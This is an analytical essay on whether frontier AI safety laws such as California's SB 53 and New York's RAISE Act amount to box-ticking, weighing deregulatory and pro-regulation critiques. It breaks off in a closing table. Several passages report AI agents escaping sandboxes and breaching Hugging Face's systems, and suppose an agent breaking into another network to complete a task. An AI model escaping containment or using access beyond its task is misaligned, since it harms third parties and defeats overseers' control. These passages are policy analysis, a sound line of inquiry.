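# The box-ticking criticism of AI safety rules, from opponents and advocates of regulation

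## What the box-ticking criticism says and which rules it targets

The box-ticking criticism of AI safety rules is the claim that the rules make companies produce documents without making their systems safer. It is aimed mainly at laws on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using the most computing power. These laws require a company to publish a written account of how it manages severe risks and to send certain reports to a government office. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

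People who want less regulation of AI make this criticism, and so do people who want more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which wants less, objects in *Who Regulates AI?* to "paperwork-heavy compliance regimes" in state bills on how companies build models, and prefers rules on harmful uses of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation that wants stronger safeguards, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its own published commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The brief also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

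Both a16z and Americans for Responsible Innovation doubt that a published document alone gives the public much protection. The a16z remark was about state AI bills in general, and the firm counted more than 1,000 of them in a single year. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave SB 53 some credit because publication lets outside experts criticise what companies do. Opponents of regulation conclude that states should drop duties to publish or never pass them, while advocates conclude that states should add checks a company can fail.

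The two camps are also less fixed than this suggests. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, while Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, praised it as more balanced than an earlier California bill. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in 2026.

### One hazard, three kinds of rule

Suppose a legislature wants to act on AI models that can break into computer systems on an attacker's behalf. The hazard is no longer hypothetical: Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The legislature could start with a documentation duty, which is a legal duty to write, publish, file or follow a procedure, with no fixed level of safety to reach:

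> Before releasing a model, the developer shall publish a description of how it assesses whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and of what it does if the model can. The developer shall follow that description.

A careful company and a careless one can both comply with this, provided the careless one is honest about how little it does. The legislature might instead write a substantive test, a check of the AI system or its safeguards that the developer can fail, with a consequence for failing:

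> Before release, a state-approved testing body shall spend thirty days trying to make the model, with its safeguards on, break into a set of simulated company networks. If the model breaks into more than one in twenty, the developer shall not release it until it passes a repeat test.

The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be most of the work. Somebody has to decide which networks to simulate, how skilled the testers should be and how much success is too much. An outcome rule avoids those decisions by forbidding or penalising a result and leaving the method to the company:

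> A developer shall not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of serious cyberattacks. A developer whose model materially contributes to such an attack shall pay for the damage.

Under this kind of rule, the company does not have to publish anything and can run whatever tests it likes. A court or regulator has the difficult job of deciding what "unreasonable" means, and the company has to pay only after an attack has succeeded.

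A company might promise in its framework to run an internal hacking test before each release. If the model breaks into the target and managers still approve its release after a review, as the framework allows, the company has fully met the documentation duty. But it would probably have failed the substantive test, and it has taken a serious legal risk under the outcome rule. Another company that guards its model very well but forgets to publish anything has broken only the documentation duty. A company can therefore comply without being safe, which is what the box-ticking criticism is about, or be safe without complying.

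An independent audit, a check by an outside body, enforces a documentation duty if the auditor asks whether the company followed its own framework. It is much closer to a substantive test if the auditor tries to defeat the safeguards.

Legislators have drafted the stricter kinds of rules. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Tran, it would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. New York's legislature passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models posing certain risks.

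### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 mostly requires documentation. Its full text, on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, covers two tiers of developers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties have applied since 1 January 2026.

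| Duty | Who owes it | Content and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Write, implement, comply with and publish a document on managing catastrophic risk; review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators |
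| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Tell the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
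| Ban on false statements | All frontier developers | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers the ban extends to statements about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation; large developers also provide an anonymous internal channel |

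A large developer that breaches the publishing, reporting or false-statement duties, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

None of these duties sets a level of danger that a model must stay below. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the capability thresholds that would worry it, the mitigations it applies, and its use of third parties to assess both. The company chooses the thresholds. Read literally, the text allows a developer that used no outside evaluators to comply by reporting that it used none.

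The law does more than require paperwork, though, because the state can now enforce frameworks that companies used to publish voluntarily and could abandon quietly. But each company still chooses what to promise, which gives it a reason to promise less.

The false-statement ban raises a similar worry. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued in the comments that the ban rewards companies for keeping quiet about catastrophic risk. The summary's author, who considers the law a good step to build on, replied that companies cannot keep quiet because they must publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. That answer works much less well for interviews and blog posts, where companies can still lawfully stay silent, than for the mandatory documents. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

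The definitions narrow the law further. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model that guides a human hacker through each step of a break-in seems to fall outside this definition, even if the damage is enormous. Most reportable incidents also require injury, death or catastrophic harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this limit while narrowing the bill. An AI system that quietly copied another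 company's database would normally trigger no report, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

The law's drafters claimed little more for it than this. Another California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to achieve safety and accountability. In its findings, the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

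Other jurisdictions have adopted much the same design. New York's RAISE Act, effective from January 2027, also requires published safety protocols and incident reports but has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has the same two thresholds, a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports and, as the National Law Review notes, annual outside audits of whether companies comply with their frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Congress has passed no comparable law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey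 of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three states' laws.

A criticism of SB 53's design therefore applies to most current law on frontier AI, but not necessarily to every state AI bill, since many cover other subjects, such as labels on AI-generated content or the disclosure of training data.

### What the duty costs and what it changes

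Critics who call a duty "box-ticking" are claiming both that it is a burden and that it changes nothing, and each claim needs its own evidence.

a16z told Axios (2025) that startups would struggle with the "extraordinarily expensive" burden of mandatory disclosure. The firm was responding to a wide range of proposals in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. SB 53's thresholds spare almost all startups. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, though it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The complaint that many states will each write their own version fits SB 53 better. The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, warned of "50-state compliance regimes" in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025). The large companies that lobbied against the bill complained of duplicative reporting.

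On the claim that the duty changes nothing, Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already say they do. If so, the law has added little at those companies and should also have cost them little, which conflicts with the criticism that it is expensive. A duty can be both expensive and useless only if it makes companies do new work that has no value. That describes symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the visible forms a law requires but leaves its underlying practice unchanged. The effect may also differ between companies, because a publication duty has more to change where reporting has been poor. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and Tran gives xAI as an example of a laboratory that had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing.

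Safety-minded critics often make the weaker claim that the duty changes too little. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten governance principles, found partial or vague alignment, and asked whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. This claim is reason enough to strengthen the law but a poor argument for repealing it, because a duty that helps a little at low cost is still worth having.

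### What each conclusion needs besides the criticism

Even the strongest case that a duty does not reduce risk leaves open whether a legislature should repeal or replace it. The legislature has reason to repeal the duty if other safeguards already cover the risk, and to replace it if a rule that works is available.

The argument for repeal must also assume either that other existing law is enough or that a better version of the duty is unattainable, because nobody knows how to write one or no legislature would pass it. If neither is true, a useless documentation duty is a reason to repair the law. a16z argues that existing law is enough, just as the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer without a separate code for how manufacturers make hammers. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether punishment after the event can deal with harms on the scale that SB 53 describes.

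A critic who argues for stronger rules has to show that tests can tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one reliably enough to carry legal consequences, and that legislatures can pass laws requiring them. Legislatures have a mixed record on this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates sought mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither state's law kept them. Illinois then enacted mandatory audits with almost no dissent.

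Existing law may fall short, and there may be no reliable test ready either. In that case, a documentation duty might be the best rule available for now, though neither group of critics is keen to draw that conclusion.

Defenders of these laws say that asking whether a framework made any model safer in 2026 is too narrow, because part of the benefit would come later, through better-informed rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers face a dilemma, since acting before there is enough evidence may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect the missing evidence and let government verify companies' claims. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

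The defence depends on someone checking the documents, and on that point the statute better supports Americans for Responsible Innovation. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but it requires no routine outside check of whether a company follows its framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The public has also seen little of the evidence the law is supposed to produce, because the state's annual anonymised summaries of incident and whistleblower reports do not begin until January 2027.

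## The case for fewer rules

Opponents of documentation duties often cite how American law has treated earlier technologies. Governments largely let people develop computers and web protocols freely, and punished those who used them to commit crimes. a16z wants legislators to treat AI the same way. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, described many bills as "paperwork proposals" in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation that followed the White House's March 2026 framework for AI legislation. His examples were audits and impact assessments (written accounts of the harm a product might do). He accepted that an impact assessment might prevent fraud in some circumstances, but thought the chances "pretty small".

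### Aiming at the harm

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* makes the argument at greater length. To reduce fraud, a government can prosecute the people who commit it, or it can require developers to assess in advance whether their tools might be used for fraud. a16z prefers prosecution: "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target."

An assessment prevents a crime only if the developer foresees the misuse, describes it honestly and chooses a safeguard that works, and the fraudster then gives up instead of switching to another tool. A prosecutor needs only evidence of the crime, whichever model the fraudster used.

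Existing law also covers much of the harm. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. But a16z thinks enforcement is missing, so it wants prosecutors and regulators to have more money, staff and technical expertise. It adds that legislators who see weak enforcement will be tempted to regulate development, because verifying compliance is easier than prosecuting harmful conduct.

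The trade group NetChoice makes a similar comparison in its *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), which points out that the law does not hold a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal types a fraudulent letter. City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) complains that New York's RAISE Act treats the model as the main place to prevent harm, and so risks "turning a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden".

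The car comparison helps the critics less than they suggest, because the law also regulates how companies build cars and makes manufacturers pay for defective ones. In a more careful version, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a16z that a state may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine for the whole country. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules on engines, but it does not show that there should be no rules.

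### Fixed costs and small firms

Critics argue that a safety document costs about the same to produce whatever the size of the company. If it cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 10% for one that brings in $20 million. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House deputy chief technology officer, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful." If small companies drop out, a few large ones are left in the market and users have less choice.

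Even a short document can be expensive. Perault's *AI Model Facts* explains that a company facing penalties for inaccurate or incomplete disclosures has to pay people to make sure there are no errors. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers for this, while a startup may have none.

In May 2025, eight organisations and one individual policy expert made a related case to New York's legislative leaders in a letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories, who included NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress, warned that consumers might end up less protected if developers spent too much time on "pre-deployment compliance checklists and fixed documentation criteria" that new technology could make obsolete. Developers have a limited number of people who understand safety, and filling in forms leaves those people less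 time to work on the models.

The signatories also wrote that the bill's supporters had not shown that it would "meaningfully advance AI safety", but they gave little evidence for their own side. They counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York but did not estimate what compliance would cost any of them, or how much safety work it would displace. Their objections went beyond paperwork, since the draft they saw included annual independent audits and, as they read it, made developers liable for other people's misuse.

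### Reports that nobody uses

Critics also doubt that regulators can do much with the documents they receive. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, broadly supports SB 53 but warns that companies could hand over information that "checks the box" and teaches officials little about real problems. Under SB 53, large developers normally send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments each quarter, whether or not there is anything new to report. If the state does not analyse these summaries and share what it learns, Reason expects "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the true risks.

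The statute allows a different schedule, but the worry is sensible. If five developers each file four summaries a year and all twenty report no material change, an official who cannot test the models has no way to tell which reports were prepared carefully.

NetChoice, a trade association, extends the complaint from documents to the audits meant to check them. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) calls the audit requirement both an "impossible compliance burden" and "theater". The group argues that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for the safety of frontier models, and that nobody can audit against terms as vague as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It asks whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01%.

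Anyone drafting such a law should answer that question. However, NetChoice also objected when legislators tried to supply part of what Illinois lacked. Under a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the auditors. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, said that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. That concern is legitimate, but it is separate from the lack of qualified auditors, and licensing would not resolve it.

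### What the critics would do instead

Few of these critics want to leave AI wholly to the market, and they disagree about how much of the documentation to keep.

| Critic | Rule in dispute | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| a16z | State rules on how companies build models | Punish harmful use; fund enforcement; have a federal office test for catastrophic capabilities; require a short fact sheet for powerful models |
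| R Street Institute and co-signatories | RAISE Act, as drafted in May 2025 | Target specific misuses; enforce existing law; encourage industry best practice and safety research |
| NetChoice | Audits in Illinois's SB 315 | Remove them, or first study whether anyone can carry them out |
| Reason Foundation | Reports under SB 53 | Keep the law; make the state use the information; align definitions between states |

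Reason's position shows that a free-market critic can use the box-ticking criticism to improve a documentation duty. Reason also has a strategic motive, as it warns that legislators may reach for "heavier tools" if the reports turn into routine filings.

The fact sheet a16z proposes would require much less of developers than SB 53 does. Perault suggests it could give a model's release date, training data cut-off date and supported languages, along with the location of the company's headquarters and a link to the terms of service. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. State laws already require some of this. Transparency reports under the Illinois law must cover intended uses and supported languages, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. So a16z and the states can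 probably agree on disclosing basic facts, and their main dispute is over documents about risk. A customer could use the fact sheet to choose a chatbot, but a regulator could learn almost nothing from it about whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

Perault has a constitutional reason for leaving risk out. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts are the easiest to defend. He cites two California laws that a federal appeals court blocked in part. One required companies to assess whether their services exposed children to harmful material, and the other required social media companies to report on their content moderation. The court held that both laws compelled companies to express opinions. Perault expects courts to treat forecasts of AI risk the same way. If he is right, states could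 still require companies to disclose a release date, but not the judgements about danger that make a safety framework useful.

Federal officials have been closer to the critics than to the states. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the nonbinding framework cautions against vague standards, open-ended liability and fragmented state regulation. A single clear disclosure law could address these complaints about uncertainty and duplication. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the framework, similarly urges Congress to set national disclosure duties. Its paper *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* notes that the framework calls for no transparency or testing requirements for frontier companies. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*,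 the administration has instead largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

### Can a duty be both crushing and empty?

Critics often argue both that AI safety rules do little for safety and that they favour large companies. The American Innovators Network is a coalition of startups and venture capital firms, including a16z, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* claims that the RAISE Act would have "little impact on the safety of kids or consumers" and would hand much of the AI market to "entrenched tech companies". Perault's colleague Collin McCune asked whether documents like SB 53's safety framework are "actually keeping people safe", then called them a barrier that favours "the people with the most lawyers".

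These claims are compatible if the rules impose costs on some companies and leave the conduct of others unchanged. A large developer that already publishes a safety framework would carry on much as before, while a new competitor would have to hire lawyers and write one from scratch. Decent evidence supports the claim about large developers. Perault himself notes that many developers publish system cards, which describe how a model works and how they trained it, and that Anthropic publishes a policy on its safety practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

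The part of the complaint about competitors is weaker, because the law can only burden competitors it covers. It was stronger against the first draft of the RAISE Act, which, according to Reason, covered some smaller models that cost as little as $5 million to build. The computing threshold in the current laws exempts almost all startups. a16z replies that such thresholds become outdated as computing gets cheaper. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, one speaker calls any fixed number "a time bomb", and the participants suggest that revenue may be a better way to identify startups. SB 53 already uses revenue to help determine which companies have its heaviest duties.

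Startups may still be affected indirectly. A National Law Review article predicts that the Illinois law will reshape vendor contracts and the checks that businesses make before buying AI. A small company that builds its product on a large developer's model could therefore face new contract terms even though the law does not cover it. That would be a real burden, but it seems far from a crushing one.

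A duty can also raise the cost of a document without changing the practice it describes. Once a company can be fined for a false statement, lawyers will review text that engineers used to publish on their own. Their review might make the document more accurate, which would be some benefit for the expense, but it might also make the document vaguer. In that case, the critics are right that the company is spending more money to give the public less information.

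Duplication between states is the clearest case of cost without benefit, since ten versions of a framework would protect people no better than one. There has been little duplication among the frontier laws so far. Mondaq reports that OpenAI wrote a single governance framework to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another trade group opposed it. The endorsements suggest that two of the companies that would do the paperwork find it bearable. McCune would probably be unpersuaded, because he thinks large companies shape rules to shut out rivals. But a rule shuts out a rival only if it applies to the rival or to its suppliers, so his objection depends on where the thresholds are set.

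Nobody has good figures on what AI safety rules cost or achieve. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a paper by two a16z executives on constitutional challenges to state AI laws, concedes that judges rarely have systematic data on either costs or benefits. It proposes that legislators publish estimates of both before passing a law, that a government office check the estimates every six to twelve months, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously. These are good proposals, but they also mean that a16z has been calling disclosure rules extraordinarily expensive without the data it thinks a court would need.

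Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, answers the objection about cost by comparing the act with New York's cybersecurity rules, which also require companies to run security programmes, document them and report breaches. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he writes that those rules "formalized what responsible companies already do" and that Wall Street did not leave. This is a fair reply to the charge that the laws are "crushing", but it partly supports the charge that they are "empty", because any benefit would have to come from the less responsible companies.

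Compliance costs may also fall. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will plausibly do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. Frazier also made the engine comparison, so the argument does not come only from enthusiasts for regulation. Cheap compliance would weaken the objection about fixed costs, but it would not address Reason's worry, because a state office that cannot use twenty human-written summaries will not learn more from two hundred written by a model.

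### When punishment comes too late

Fraud is a convenient example for a16z because it is common, its victims complain, and there is usually someone to prosecute. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and punishment afterwards works less well for those.

Someone who wants to release a biological weapon may not be afraid of prison. The developer is easier to deter, but it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to that amount. If the developer has only $10 billion, its expected liability is at most $10 million, and the threat of being sued gives it no reason to spend more. A legal cap on damages of $1 billion would cut that figure to $1 million.

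a16z wants lawmakers to consider such caps, along with a deadline after a product's release beyond which nobody can sue. It would also presume that the user, and not the developer, is liable for what a general-purpose model produces in response to a prompt. So although the firm says that existing law is often adequate, it does not want to leave existing law as it is. Its worry is that if plaintiffs keep winning cases over users' misuse, only the richest companies will be able to build AI at all. It also fears that developers would respond by making models refuse whole categories of harmless requests. Both are reasonable fears about everyday harms. They are much less persuasive about mass death, where refusing some harmless questions about dangerous viruses may be a price worth paying.

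a16z does allow for harms of different sizes. It accepts that liability may need to vary where the risk includes loss of life or damage to society as a whole, although the special regimes it mentions are for medicine, mental health and children. For catastrophic risks, its roadmap suggests that a federal office identify and test dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and the ability to evade human control. This is a significant concession, because it puts government tests of models ahead of any harmful use.

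The concession does not extend to a substantive test. Perault said that if developers had to reach a set score on a government benchmark before release, "we hear that as licensing". He trusts CAISI to design a workable benchmark today, but expects a few large companies would eventually shape it in their favour. He would prefer many affordable benchmarks, with published results that customers can compare. This can help customers avoid a bad product, but it does little to protect people from someone else's model.

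Use-based rules are even harder to apply to harm that no user intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so a court could at least treat it as the user. But suppose a customer gives an agent an innocent task and the agent breaks into another company's network to finish it. The customer didn't intend a crime and may not have been able to foresee one. a16z would let a court hold the developer responsible where the fault is clearly the developer's, but its example is a product designed to do wrong. a16z says much less about a developer that was merely careless.

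The firm suggests that any legal duty of care should cover only harm that a developer could reasonably have anticipated. A court applying that standard would want to know what the developer tested for and found, and a documentation duty helps create that record.

Critics can fairly point out that SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents reached Hugging Face that summer, and that neither its published frameworks nor its reporting rules stopped them. One breach cannot show how many others the law prevented, but it shows that publishing a framework is not enough to contain an agent. Laws against computer intrusion had been in force for decades and did not stop the agents either, so the breach is as much evidence against relying on existing law as against documentation duties.

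## The case for rules with tests and required outcomes

Safety researchers criticised company-written safety rules about two years before any American state put them into law. In 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a set of promises about which safeguards it would add as its models became more capable. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, urged other companies to write their own. Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, replied that dangerous industries already had a better method of managing risk, and that these policies left out its most important part.

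### Risk management without a risk limit

The method Campos had in mind starts by setting an acceptable level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The organisation then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until every estimate falls within the limit. Campos cites the American requirement for nuclear reactors, under which a design should in theory suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years.

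Scaling policies had no such limit. Anthropic's policy described models in one of its more dangerous categories as "unlikely" to be able to keep themselves running in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. If the company never says, nobody can tell after an accident whether it misjudged the risk or was unlucky. ARC Evals had suggested that a warning sign for biological weapons would be a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree do as well as specialists with doctorates do without AI. Campos asked why the cut-off was "most", and whether it would be fine if only a tenth of those people could do it.

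Campos also thought the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a developer can carry on until a test reveals a dangerous capability. He wanted the developer to have to show that the risk is acceptable, with "we don't know" counted as a failure. He accepted that this is much harder for a language model than for a reactor, because engineers understand how reactors fail, but he did not think the difficulty justified a lower standard.

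He also criticized what he called the "white knight clause", which would let a company keep building a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would build it first. Every company thinks of itself as careful, so they could all use the exception. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

A numerical limit is only as good as the risk estimates that companies compare with it, and Campos's argument is weaker on this point. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that a model in Anthropic's category would cause human extinction, and reports informal guesses of up to 5%. He proposed a better method, in which an independent body would select a panel of experts to estimate risks such as the yearly chance that a particular foreign government steals the model. The panel would make its methods public. It is far from clear that it could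 produce figures reliable enough to put in a statute.

Some of what Campos complained about has changed. The promises he criticised were voluntary, but California's Attorney General can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, legislators built on the companies' existing policies because they could not have passed a law that replaced them.

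The content of the promises has improved less. In a study for the organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), including Campos, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on risk. The scores depend on criteria the critics chose, but anyone can check whether a framework sets a limit.

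A few companies have adopted parts of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a campaign group's ranking of developers, found that only Meta had thresholds based on outcomes, though the institute thought the trigger for safeguards was too high. xAI had numerical thresholds but did not specify what it would do if a model crossed one. By July 2026, with legal deadlines approaching in the United States and Europe, five large developers had published fuller frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that these still "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Anthropic had loosened its policy earlier that year.

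### Enforceable promises with no minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes much the same complaint about SB 53, arguing that nothing in the law would stop a company from declaring that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that had made a serious promise could drop it without anyone's approval by publishing a new framework and its reasons for the change.

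ARI also points out that SB 53 grants no emergency powers. If a company discovers that a model already in use poses a substantial catastrophic risk, the law does not itself require the company to reduce that risk, though the company's framework might.

ARI's complaint about updating is a good reason not to copy SB 53 into federal law, but it is hardly a criticism of what California did. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise its definitions when they go out of date, while Congress might take years to do so. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers are covered and which incidents they must report.

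Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit*, a companion to the gap analysis, objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law also does not define an adequate risk assessment. The essay says such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight". It favors performance standards, serious enforcement and an institution that can investigate. The gap analysis notes that the vetoed SB 1047 also included bans on deployment and a dedicated regulatory board.

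The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure is not enough by itself, which few defenders of SB 53 would deny, but not whether either problem would have been worse without it. SB 53's average score of 1.75 out of 5 on the essay's four principles is also weak evidence, because one of the principles is the handling of training data, which the law was never meant to regulate.

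Legal academics Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that compliance with the European Union's AI Act tends to become "a binary tick-box activity". A regulator can confirm that a company tested a system and completed the documents without judging whether it did either well. Whether compliance makes anyone safer then depends on how well legislators guessed which procedures would prevent harm.

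Reed and colleagues think European law prescribes procedures in too much detail, while ARI thinks California's SB 53 leaves too much to companies. Both designs can produce paperwork that does little for safety, so more detailed requirements would not necessarily fix SB 53.

Reed and colleagues also describe a perverse incentive for companies to monitor their AI agents less. Close monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can later use against the company, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim not to have known. The paper, which had funding from Microsoft, is mostly about businesses that use AI, but the incentive seems just as strong for a frontier developer that has to report what it finds.

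Safety campaigners seem to use words like "box-ticking" and "paperwork" less often than opponents of regulation do. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) worries about "toothless frameworks", written so that nothing binds the company. The idea is much the same, but his wording makes it clear that he wants the rules to constrain companies.

### What the critics would require instead

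After AI agents escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Consumer Reports wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that September. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, and for compulsory independent audits. They did not specify which tests a model would have to pass.

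ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 requires neither check. A standing team would inspect each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks, and other officials would test the models. The regulator could tighten the standards over time but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

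The plan would cover only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI would give this work to the government partly because it thinks no healthy market for private AI auditors exists yet. NetChoice made a similar point when it opposed Illinois's audits, but ARI concludes that the government should do the work until private auditors are ready. That would take a lot of money and some very well-paid officials, so ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

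*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that voluntary promises fail because companies compete, and that someone outside the company needs the authority to block a release. A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have created a new federal agency with emergency powers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, it also contained rules on permits, hardware monitoring and civil liability. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe.

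| Demand | What would stop a model | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit (Campos) | An estimated risk above the limit | The developer shows that the risk is acceptable |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models (New York's June 2025 bill, cited with approval by ARI) | A risk that a court considers unreasonable | The state shows that the risk is unreasonable |
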